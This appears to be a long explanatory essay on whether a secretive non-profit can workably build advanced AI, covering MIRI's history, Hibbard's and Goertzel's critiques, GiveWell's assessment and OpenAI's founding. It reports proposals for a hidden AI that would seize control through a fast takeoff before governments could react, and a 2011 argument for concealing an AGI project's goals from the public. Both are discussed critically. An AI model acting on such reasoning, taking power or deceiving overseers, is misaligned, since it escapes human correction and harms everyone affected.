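# Whether secretive non-profit development of advanced AI is a workable model

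## What is a secretive non-profit AI project?

A secretive non-profit AI project is a charity or similar body that tries to build advanced artificial intelligence, or to make it safe, without publishing how its system works. The idea dates from about 2000. In July 2000, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a US charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose it first reported on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was its word for AI that reliably benefits humanity. In 2018 MIRI adopted a "nondisclosed by default" policy, under which research results stay internal unless someone decides to release them.

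### Three separate properties

A secretive non-profit AI project is a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI and keeps its work secret. People often conflate these three properties, although each can occur without the others.

A non-profit has no owners to whom it may distribute profits, and the law holds it to a stated purpose. It may still charge for services, pay high salaries and grow very rich. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A benevolent mission does not make an organisation a non-profit. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All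 three promise to serve humanity, but Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company. An intermediate form, the public benefit corporation, has shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders.

Closed development means building AI without publishing the design, the code or the trained model. Many businesses work this way. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 independent AI laboratories founded over two years, of which only slightly more than half had published any code. Secretive businesses and non-profits look much the same from outside, but businesses usually keep secrets to protect their lead in the market, while the non-profits' rationale is to keep dangerous ideas away from careless developers.

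These projects differ from think tanks and campaign groups because they intend to build something. It matters little if a policy institute keeps its drafts private, but a group's private decisions may affect everyone if it is developing a system that could outdo human researchers, or the safety method that such a system would depend on. An organisation can also move from one category to the other. MIRI, for example, has emphasised governance and work with policymakers since 2023.

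### What a project can disclose or hide

Secrecy comes in degrees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper of 2017, describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of more or less. Even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, he points out, for instance by putting webcams and microphones in their offices so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings. AI also lacks the settled vocabulary of ordinary open-source software. As Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* explains, an AI system bundles software, data and learned parameters, and a developer can open or close each piece independently. Finer breakdowns run to over a dozen elements. For judging a secretive project, nine things matter most:

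- Existence: the fact that there is a project at all.
- Goals: what the group wants to build, for whose benefit, and what it would do if it succeeded.
- Design plan: an account of how the system should work and why it should be safe, as distinct from its code.
- Scientific ideas: algorithms and general findings, which other developers could use in quite different designs.
- Code: the programs that train and run the system.
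- Data: the text, images and other records from which the system learns.
- Trained model: the numerical parameters, or "weights", that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the system without repeating the training. Releasing them gives a model "open weights".
- Capabilities: what the system can do, including results that the group would find embarrassing or alarming.
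- Safety methods: the techniques for training, testing and restraining the system.

These items reveal very different amounts. Someone who obtains the weights has a working system, while someone who reads the design plan has only an argument and perhaps a head start. A recent example is LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true, without goals of its own. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical case for the safety of this design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out such a case at length, with an informal argument, objections to it, the assumptions behind it, a bound on the risk, and the requirements that a concrete design would have to meet. Critics can examine that reasoning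 in detail without gaining a system they can run. Timing also matters. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in April, Bengio said he had not yet published the mathematics.

A group can be open about some parts of its work and secretive about others. Suppose a charity called Lantern employs twenty researchers. On its website, it publishes its trustees' names, its intention to build a general-purpose AI, a sixty-page design plan and a description of its safety tests. It keeps its code, training data and weights on computers with no internet connection. It has also found an algorithm that makes training ten times cheaper, but it tells nobody. It shows its capability results to three outside evaluators, who sign an agreement not to share them.

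A rival that wants to copy Lantern would find it closed, because Lantern hides the valuable parts, which are the cheap algorithm and the weights. A safety researcher who wants to know whether the plan makes sense would find it fairly open, but could not find bugs in the code or check that the code follows the plan. If Lantern published the algorithm and hid the plan, it would help rivals more and critics less. Whether the group should be secret therefore depends on what it would hide and from whom, and Bostrom reaches different verdicts on different kinds of openness.

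### AGI, alignment and fast takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people across that range. Neither definition depends on how the system works inside or what it would try to do.

Alignment means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. This is difficult because developers train a system on behaviour they can observe, and a system that behaves well in every test may behave differently in a situation nobody tried. Testing can reveal failures, as Singh notes, but it cannot prove that none remain. Alignment in this sense also does not ensure that the makers' aims are good. Bengio warns that people could use a technically safe AI to entrench a dictatorship.

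Fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that happens too quickly for others to respond. The usual proposed mechanism is self-improvement, in which an AI that can do AI research designs a better version of itself, which does better research and designs a still better version, and so on. A three-month takeoff counts as fast if governments and rival developers would need a year to respond.

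A small secret project looks possible to people who believe in a fast takeoff. If the AI itself does most of the work needed to get from human level to superintelligence, its makers only have to reach human level. The size of their staff would hardly matter after that, so a dozen people with the right idea could overtake a company of thousands. They would also have to keep their secret only until the takeoff began, because nobody would have time to copy them afterwards.

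The same belief makes the project seem important. The first system to go through a fast takeoff would have no equals to check it, so its aims would shape whatever came next, and a mistake in those aims might be impossible to correct. On this view, it matters a great deal whether a careful group or a careless one gets there first. Publishing research then looks reckless, because it might give a careless group the one idea it lacks.

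The value of a head start depends on the speed of takeoff. If a rival is six months behind the leader and takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader's system will be vastly superhuman more than five months before the rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts five years, the rival starts when the leader is only a tenth of the way through, and the two then compete for years in a contest where money, computers and staff count heavily. A small charity would probably lose that contest. Starting first would also matter less, because other developers and governments would have years to react.

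The argument for a small, secretive project is incomplete even if takeoff is fast, because AI that improves quickly after reaching human level could still be expensive to bring to that level. If getting there takes enormous computing power, a fast takeoff favours the richest developer, and secrecy would not change that. A fast takeoff would also leave no time for anyone to correct the small group's errors.

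### The main organisations

Few organisations have ever combined all three properties. The ones that come up most often in this debate differ in both legal form and openness:

| Organisation | Legal form | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| SIAI/MIRI | Non-profit | Goals public; research internal by default under the 2018 policy |
| OpenAI in 2015 | Non-profit | Openness part of its public identity |
| OpenAI now | Public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation | Leading models closed; some open-weight models |
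| Safe Superintelligence | Company with outside investors | Goal public; research closed |
| LawZero | Non-profit | Goals, design plan and safety argument public |
| Ai2 | Non-profit | Training data, code and weights public for its fully open models |
| EleutherAI | Non-profit | Training data, code and weights public for its Pythia models |

OpenAI needs two rows because it has changed on both counts. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement announced in October 2025, in which the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls and partly owns a business, OpenAI Group PBC. Catherine Bracy (2026), a critic of the restructuring, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share lets the Foundation control the board even if it sells its 26% stake. On openness, the ACLU notes that the open-weight models OpenAI released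 in August 2025 were its first in over five years.

Safe Superintelligence is a business, but it is as secretive as any organisation in the table. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with a safe superintelligence as its only planned product. When the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in July, it said it had first obtained rare access to the company's "closely guarded research". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same month that the company had raised more than $7 billion without releasing any notable model or research paper. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

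Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle) and EleutherAI, by contrast, build models as non-profits and hide very little, so the non-profit legal form does not itself require secrecy. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) distinguishes the institute's fully open releases, which include training data and code, from releases of weights alone. Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Models* lists Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia among the few models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

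No organisation in the table is currently a non-profit that builds advanced AI and keeps its design secret. MIRI came closest under its 2018 policy. Evidence about this model therefore has to come from organisations that only partly fit it, each of which lacks a feature that may matter.

### Four tests of "workable"

Four questions determine whether such a project is workable, and a bad answer to any one of them is enough to rule it out.

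Judging whether a secretive non-profit project is safer requires comparing it with a realistic alternative, such as the same researchers publishing their work, or large companies building AGI without them. Hiding a design may keep useful ideas from careless developers, but it also keeps the design from outsiders who might have spotted a fatal mistake. The secretive project is safer only if the protection outweighs the lost criticism.

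Whether a project can keep its secret depends on what it is hiding, from whom and for how long. A thief can copy a file of weights, a departing employee will remember ideas, and an outsider may make the same discovery. If the work takes ten years and the secret lasts three, the project has not kept it long enough, even if nobody there did anything wrong.

A non-profit can employ a few theorists cheaply, but training a leading model is expensive, and a non-profit cannot sell shares to investors as Safe Superintelligence could. At the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, while a full-scale version of its system would need billions. Canada and Germany added 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports. Public money raises another difficulty,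 because LawZero says it is a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government and market pressure.

To trust a secretive non-profit AI project, outsiders would have to rely on its competence and good intentions without seeing its work. Its mission statement wouldn't show that it is honest, because a dishonest group can publish the same one. Outsiders would also have to trust whoever runs the project later, when it may have a system that people would fight to control.

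Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. Outside reviewers would catch mistakes and give the public some grounds for trust, but each one could also leak the design. Investors could pay for the computers, but they would expect a return that a non-profit may not give them. For a project to be workable, its choices about whom to let in, what to show them and whose money to take would have to pass all four tests at once.

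## How did the debates of 2001 to 2012 frame safety and secrecy?

### The Singularity Institute's plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first plan for building advanced AI was open source. Yudkowsky (2000) proposed it in *The Plan to Singularity*, some months before he co-founded the Singularity Institute. By 2010 he wanted a "seed AI", a self-improving program that starts out less intelligent than a person. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that people would need superhuman help before it matured.

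Open source appealed to him because it could supply labour. He expected programmers to have to write a mind largely by hand, and he doubted that any single project could raise enough money for that. In an open project, a good idea would attract volunteers to do the work it created, which a closed team would have to pay for. Businesses would join because early versions would make ordinary software cheaper to write. A non-profit would coordinate the effort, with one or two full-time developers at first and perhaps a couple of dozen staff later.

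Even in this plan, the last step was secret. Once the program looked ready, the institute would rent a supercomputer to run it, perhaps for a few days and a couple of million dollars. The public would find out after the AI had built enough nanotechnology to disable nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky also wanted the project to keep in mind that it might have to move to Australia or China, or go underground with anonymous contributors, if governments tried to ban it. He wanted to hide the project from politicians and protesters. He was not worried about careless rivals, because he assumed that anyone bright enough to build part of his design unaided would also be bright enough to plan sensibly.

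After the institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that the institute no longer intended to use open source and that a private research team would design the seed AI. He had wanted openness in order to attract volunteers, but he explained that he now understood the problem better and thought it might take fewer resources. He kept the open-source plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

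The institute was frank about its goal. Its announcement in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001) gave its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans. That July, a correspondent on a mailing list asked why it had no project on SourceForge, a site where volunteers shared code. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, replied that the institute might open-source some tools but not the AI itself, for three reasons:

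- Open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
- Volunteers join once there is running code that does something interesting, and an AI might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all.
- Volunteers work in loose coordination, while an AI would need a tightly knit team, especially early on.

None of these reasons is about danger. In a second message that day, Yudkowsky called the AI a "closed-source project" and said that everyone on the team would need deep understanding. The main tool he meant to release was Flare, a programming language that the institute planned to run as an open-source project, according to *PROJ: Flare* (2001). The institute also published its ideas about safety at length in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). At this stage, it was open about its goals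 and much of its design plan, but not about the AI's code.

Some people on the same lists thought this approach was too closed to succeed. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, quoted Adrian Tymes telling Yudkowsky that building the AI would in practice require publishing everything, including notes detailed enough for a stranger to build from. Tymes based this on his own experience with complex systems.

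Danger later became a reason for secrecy, as changing attitudes to an old program called Eurisko show. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko to discover and improve useful rules of thumb, and he never released its source code. In 2000 Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and said a thousand programmers would be playing with it if they could get the code. A commenter on *Let's reimplement Eurisko* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, was glad the code was unavailable, because they thought that approach led to AGI but not to Friendly AI. By 2011 the institute was giving the same reason for withholding its own work.

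### Accident or abuse of power

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the institute's most persistent critic on openness. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that it had misjudged who would control the technology. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, but rich organisations would read them, buy them or hire the people who had them, and a government might seize them. The most powerful AIs would then run on computers costing $5 billion, with goals that served their owners, such as profit or military power. Hibbard thought only a mass political movement and government regulation could prevent this. He objected in particular to the institute's claim that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get Friendly AI right.

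The institute replied within a day. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem is "people doing it by accident". He argued that a company that tried to build a profit-maximising AI would not end up ruling the world, because an AI built with so little understanding would not do what the company wanted. It would be more likely to kill everyone, including its owners. He saw little reason for conflict, since anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented humanity fairly.

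He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected all of them:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory.
- There will be no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI.
- Giving an AI a chosen morality is easy.
- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
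- The public and the developers will disagree about choices that officials can understand, and those disagreements matter more than the developers' greater competence.

Hibbard said that organisations would buy or seize the important research. Yudkowsky replied that the institute was a non-profit and that he was "not for sale at any price".

That promise addresses a worry about greed, which Yudkowsky himself considered the lesser danger. If people are likely to destroy the world by accident, outsiders need to know whether a group is competent, and its sincerity is little evidence of that. Yudkowsky got around this by treating competence and good character as nearly the same thing. He found it hard to believe that anyone who truly mastered the problem would use the solution for something "small and mean". If he was right, a secretive group that succeeded would need no watching, but outsiders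 would learn whether it had truly mastered the problem only after it switched the machine on.

In his reply of 11 May 2003, Hibbard said he had never claimed that safe AI would be easy to build or regulate. He also doubted that secrecy could last, since important algorithms had "proved impossible to keep secret for any length of time". On 26 May he quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the real disagreement was over the speed of takeoff. A hard, or fast, takeoff would not leave the time for regulation and peer review that gradual progress allows. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and vastly superhuman ones, because a machine would need long experience to acquire good judgement. He thought whistleblowers would expose a hidden project before then.

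Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. On 29 May Hibbard proposed a rule for any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10^15. The machine's only initial goal would have to be human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Inspectors would enforce the rule, and in the milder of his two versions they would work inside the design teams of licensed projects. A government could check a closed project this way without publishing its design, although Hibbard wanted to go further.

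The quarrel is also some evidence about what criticism can achieve. Hibbard had pointed out that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, and Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete. In a further message to Hibbard in June 2006, Yudkowsky said he no longer endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*. He had also found what he considered a fatal flaw in the proposal Hibbard had published in a journal in 2001. A machine that learned to value smiles from examples might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, because its training would not have ruled them out. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would not make so crude a mistake. Both men could make their criticisms without any code because they could read each other's designs.

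### Hibbard's case for open-source AI

Five years after the critique, Hibbard's *Open Source AI* turned these objections into a general case against closed development. Nobody can master every kind of work, it argues, so people let specialists, such as legislators and company directors, act as their agents. Some agents serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent. The usual remedy is transparency, which means telling those people what their agents decide and under what circumstances. Superhuman AI would affect everybody, so Hibbard saw its designers and the people who control their resources as in effect humanity's agents, whether they like it or not. He wanted the law to recognise this and to require transparency, including an open-source design.

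Much of this argument supports disclosure that stops short of open source. Publishing a project's goals, funders and decisions would expose many kinds of corruption without releasing the code. But a corrupt designer could write a selfish goal into the code, and somebody would have to read the code to find it. Inspectors could do that, provided the public trusted them.

Hibbard's next argument was that more people examining a design would catch more mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped for a design with a mathematical proof that it would stay friendly however much it changed itself. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought this distinction failed because a machine's intentions are physical, so a proof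 about them is also a proof about the physical world. If no guarantee is possible, he argued, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. If a proof is possible, it may still contain an error, and a large community could check both the proof and whether the actual program meets its conditions. Hibbard did not try to settle the empirical question of whether more readers find more errors.

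The third argument, a political one, is that an open design would make the debate more cooperative by reassuring people that they, or experts they trust, have a part in the decision. Hibbard based this on his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions, which he had released as open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and he found its users helpful and generous, while a proprietary system in his department caused mistrust. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it also comes from software that nobody could use to seize power.

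Hibbard was puzzled that the institute believed AI must meet strict constraints or cause disaster, yet its leading thinker had little patience for politics. This left it unclear who would enforce the constraints on everyone else. Hibbard wondered whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react, which the plan of 2000 had come close to describing.

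Hibbard also answered three objections to openness:

- **Misuse.** Malicious or incompetent people could take an open design and build something harmful. Hibbard replied that competent and benign people must out-compete them, and that good AIs could then restrain bad ones. This requires gradual progress. If the first system to take off wins outright, good AIs get no chance to respond to a bad one that got there first.
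- **Hard takeoff.** Some people feared that nobody would have time to react. Hibbard expected the public to spend years getting used to talking computers and household robots, and to start a serious political debate before human-level AI arrived. Democratic governments, with more resources than anyone else, would then win the race using an open design. This answer is simply a forecast that progress will be gradual.
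- **Nuclear weapons.** Secrecy about weapon designs has arguably made the world safer, so why not keep AI designs secret too? Hibbard replied that nuclear weapons are useful only for killing, and that leaders who use them destroy wealth and lose legitimacy. Leaders who used AI selfishly would grow richer and stronger, and could use it to stop anyone else from developing AI.

A fast takeoff strengthens the reply about nuclear weapons, because a group whose AI takes off first could gain power before anyone objected. It also makes finding errors more urgent, since there will be no second attempt. But it makes publication more dangerous, because one bad actor with the design might be enough to cause disaster. Hibbard therefore had good reasons to distrust a secret project whether progress was gradual or fast, but his assurance that openness would be safe held only if progress was gradual.

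### Could a closed group pull ahead?

In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the business plan of an imaginary firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It sells almost nothing, keeps its main improvements to itself, and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It plans to stay closed until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a small chance of doing this.

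A closed firm like UberTool has to outpace everyone else combined. Other firms buy each other's tools and copy each other's ideas, and UberTool gives up much of the benefit of that trade. Suppose it starts level with the rest of the economy and improves by 5% a month, while the others improve by 3%. After a year it is 26% ahead, which is not enough to take over the world. A hundredfold lead would take about twenty years, or about one year if UberTool improved by 50% a month. It has to keep its secret until it has built that lead, so a firm with only a modest advantage in speed would need decades of secrecy.

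In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky had explained why he expected the higher rate. Better tools do not make their makers cleverer, but he expected a self-improving AI's intelligence to rise sharply once it neared the human level. By 2008, nobody had observed such a process. Hanson's example shows how much a secretive group has to assume about the process before it can expect to outpace the rest of the world, though it does not prove the process impossible.

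Goertzel also doubted that assumption, and for a time the institute supported his open work. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and Goertzel held the title of the institute's director of research. When Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as leader, the institute became less involved with Goertzel and decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. He described the separation as ordinary for a small organisation and reported no quarrel over openness.

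He did quarrel with the institute's ideas, after its sympathisers filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, defined the "Scary Idea" as the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He could find no clear written argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises:

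- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them could soon drift into something that ignores them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably friendly design would very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

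Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values had changed a great deal over history and seemed robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible but expected fairly gradual progress to the level at which one could begin. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Such a proof would rest on laws of physics that scientists might revise, and it would need a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He also suspected that any efficient intelligence would be partly unpredictable.

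Goertzel pointed out that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should neither build practical AGI nor publish papers on how to build it, and should work only on provable safety. He wanted researchers instead to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot servants, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then use the resulting theory to decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He summed up this approach as proceeding "carefully and openly".

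Goertzel conceded that nasty people might misuse these early systems or rush to build something superhuman, and that developers would have to guard against this. He did not explain how they could do so while working in the open. He and the institute thus agreed that a published design could help dangerous people, but disagreed about whether humanity could recover from one such mistake.

### The 2011 argument for a secretive approach

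In July 2011 a LessWrong user asked whether people who wanted friendly AGI should eventually stop talking about it in public. The post, *Self-improving AGI* (2011), proposed a "semi-covert" international effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its members would admit to building a roughly human-level AI but keep quiet about its ability to improve itself.

The author, a German with a background in psychology, argued that either the decision to build AGI belongs to the public or experts may make it for them. If it belongs to the public, AGI's supporters must persuade a majority of the world's people. The author thought this hopeless, citing polls in which about 40% of Americans believed in creationism. So supporters who want AGI must be willing to build it without public consent. Public opinion then matters only insofar as it could help or obstruct them, and if people would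 reject the project even after a full explanation, explaining it only creates enemies. The author did not want secrecy yet, because in 2011 most outsiders thought AGI absurd, so talking about it did no harm and attracted recruits.

The author wanted to hide the project's goal and capabilities from people with a stake in the outcome because they would say no, which is a different kind of secrecy from keeping a design away from careless rivals. The author also treated a worldwide vote as the only form of consent. One reply suggested elected representatives, and the author answered that voters would choose persuasive politicians over rational ones. Having assumed from the start that the project ought to go ahead, the author never really answered a question in another reply about why a public that might forbid a reckless project was worse than a hidden group that might botch it.

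The most substantial reply, which another commenter credited to the user JoshuaZ, gave several reasons to expect secrecy to make AGI more dangerous:

- **Unseen bugs.** Almost all code contains mistakes, and the number falls as more people look at it. Cryptographers therefore assume that an unpublished system is insecure. If the first AGI might take control of everything, fewer readers means a greater chance of a fatal error.
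- **Unshared warnings.** A team may discover that a promising line of research leads to an AI that seems nice but isn't. A secret team is less likely to tell the others. If three teams each know of a different trap, each may fall into one that another has already found.
- **Lost trust.** A project that lies about its aims, and gives people even an inkling of this, will find that they doubt everything else it claims. JoshuaZ added that the post itself had made its author a liability to any AGI project, because people would now have less reason to believe that an open project with such a member was really open.

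The point about warnings deserved more attention in the thread. A team can share a warning without sharing a working design. It might report that a training method produced deceptive behaviour and leave out how to make the method efficient. Some warnings reveal a useful technique, but a group that keeps everything secret by habit will also withhold warnings that don't.

There was a good objection to the comparison with cryptography. Publishing code lets people run it as well as check it. The world survived people running early, faulty versions of today's trusted ciphers, but it may not survive a stranger running a nearly finished AGI that still has faults. A defender of open source answered that altered copies of open programs rarely cause serious trouble, because they lack the marketing, contacts and support that a program needs to succeed. That is true of word processors, but a self-improving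 AI might cause serious trouble without having any customers.

One commenter argued that if a friendly AI project is already right about everything and has all its funding, secrecy helps by keeping outsiders from interfering. Otherwise, secrecy deprives the project of people who could find bugs, give money and discuss ideas. A project can't tell from the inside whether it is right about everything, so it has good reason to keep at least some informed critics. The original author accepted JoshuaZ's points and added that if anyone leaked the truth about a disguised project, the public backlash would be fatal.

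### How donors judged a group that held back its work

By 2011 secrecy had become a practical problem for the Singularity Institute, because it had to persuade donors that it was competent. In February of that year Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and the investor Peter Thiel had given it $250,000 over the previous year. If it ever had the right team and the theoretical groundwork, a project to build friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year.

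Karnofsky saw few achievements that an outsider could recognise. He wanted patents, publications or commercial inventions, or support from people well placed to judge. The institute said it was working on academic papers and affiliations but was less sure about the rest. It said its mission was to ensure that somebody built friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI in general "could therefore be dangerous". Karnofsky replied that a team with unique insights should be able to produce something harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. That would bring in money and prestige and give the staff a test other than their own intuitions. The institute disagreed but said it was still discussing the matter.

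The idea that such products would be harmless is weaker now, because today's most general AI systems grew largely out of work on language. Karnofsky's request for a test was still reasonable. A group may publish nothing because its results are dangerous or because it has none, and a donor cannot tell which from the lack of publications.

Three months later Karnofsky put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to the institute. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagree about whether a research group should have to show by-products. Tallinn compared the work to searching for a cure for a terminal disease, where nobody would demand that the cure also have some other use. He admitted that he knew little of the institute's research output, but as a programmer who had talked with its staff, he could vouch for their intelligence. His confidence therefore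 rested mainly on meeting the staff and on their published arguments, a way of judging a group that is open to a few donors but not to the public.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the call and had a different worry. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the bomb might look nothing like what the institute imagined, and that the steps the institute thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. A group that works apart from the rest of the field would struggle to discover this kind of error.

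In emails after the call, Karnofsky suggested that AGI might take the form of a tool like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn answered that somebody could easily connect such a tool to a simple program that acted on its advice. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he thought the main danger was that its user might take over the world. Hibbard had raised the same fear in 2003. If AGI does what its owner asks, the owner's character matters a great deal, and a secretive owner's character is harder to judge.

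Later that year the Singularity Institute invited questions for its new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, and several people pressed him on openness. One feared that a team of able researchers might produce a design with a safety proof and only later discover that the proof was wrong, as often happens in cryptography. The same person wanted the institute to publish the reasoning behind its strategy, perhaps as board minutes. Muehlhauser opposed publishing minutes, partly because decisions published without explanation would look arbitrary and staff would spend a lot of time defending them. He preferred monthly progress reports, financial records and a published strategy, and admitted that the institute was starting from close to zero on transparency. The institute did publish a strategic plan in 2011. This openness concerned how the institute was run and did not commit anyone to releasing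 research on AGI.

The next year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute to donors. He argued that an AGI built to a supposedly friendly design would still be extremely dangerous, since the theory behind it could contain a mistake. He also thought the institute had avoided the kind of outside test he had asked for in 2011. Muehlhauser replied that he was working on the problems Karnofsky had raised, and Karnofsky counted this acknowledgement as a significant point in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky published longer responses that year. Better management and clearer writing could answer some of the criticism, but they could not show outsiders that the institute's unpublished research was good.

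### Shared assumptions

Both sides expected the decisive step towards AGI to be an idea. Yudkowsky wanted a small team with deep understanding, and Hibbard wrote that individual researchers would make the breakthroughs. If one insight can open the way to AGI, it matters a great deal who learns of it and when, but one group's secrecy has less effect if progress comes from many small improvements and a lot of money.

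The institute and Hibbard disagreed about computing power. The institute's early plans assumed that a charity could rent enough of it for a few days, and its 2011 estimate of several million dollars a year left little money for large machines. Hibbard expected computers that cost billions, and his guess about cost has proved much more accurate, as LawZero's funding needs illustrate. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2003 that people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might produce AI without understanding it, which he considered the most dangerous way to build it.

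Both sides also assumed that an expert could learn what an AI would do by reading its design. Hibbard wanted the public to read the source code, and the institute wanted a few careful people to write a design clear enough to support a proof. This assumption does not fit modern systems well, because their code is fairly short and most of their behaviour comes from their weights, which nobody can read like a program. Publishing the weights gives away the system without explaining it, so the danger the institute feared from openness has grown, while the benefit Hibbard expected has become harder to obtain.

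## Does hiding the design lower the danger from other developers?

Keeping a design secret protects people only if another developer would otherwise copy it and build something dangerous. The question of whether secrecy makes AI safer reached a wide audience in December 2015, when OpenAI launched as a non-profit that promised to make its work available to everyone.

### The dispute over OpenAI's founding

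OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, wanted the world to have many AIs instead of one. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that most people are good and can together contain the few who aren't. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if someone malicious obtained it.

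Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that OpenAI's founders were worried about the wrong people. Anyone using a superintelligence for evil would have to control it, and he did not expect the first people to build one to manage that. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start level. Alexander had hoped that the ablest researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving that team enough of a lead to test properly. But if the team publishes its work, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.

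Alexander said this argument requires a hard takeoff and an AI that is difficult to control. If AI improves slowly and does what its owners want, he agreed that sharing it would stop anyone from gaining too much power as its sole owner. But if an AI as clever as a cow could soon become superhuman, researchers would have to do their safety work on the cow-level system, and publishing that system would let someone else skip that work. He thought rule by a corporation was far less bad than extinction, and he expected governments to restrain any company that grew powerful gradually. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever reasoned similarly and concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

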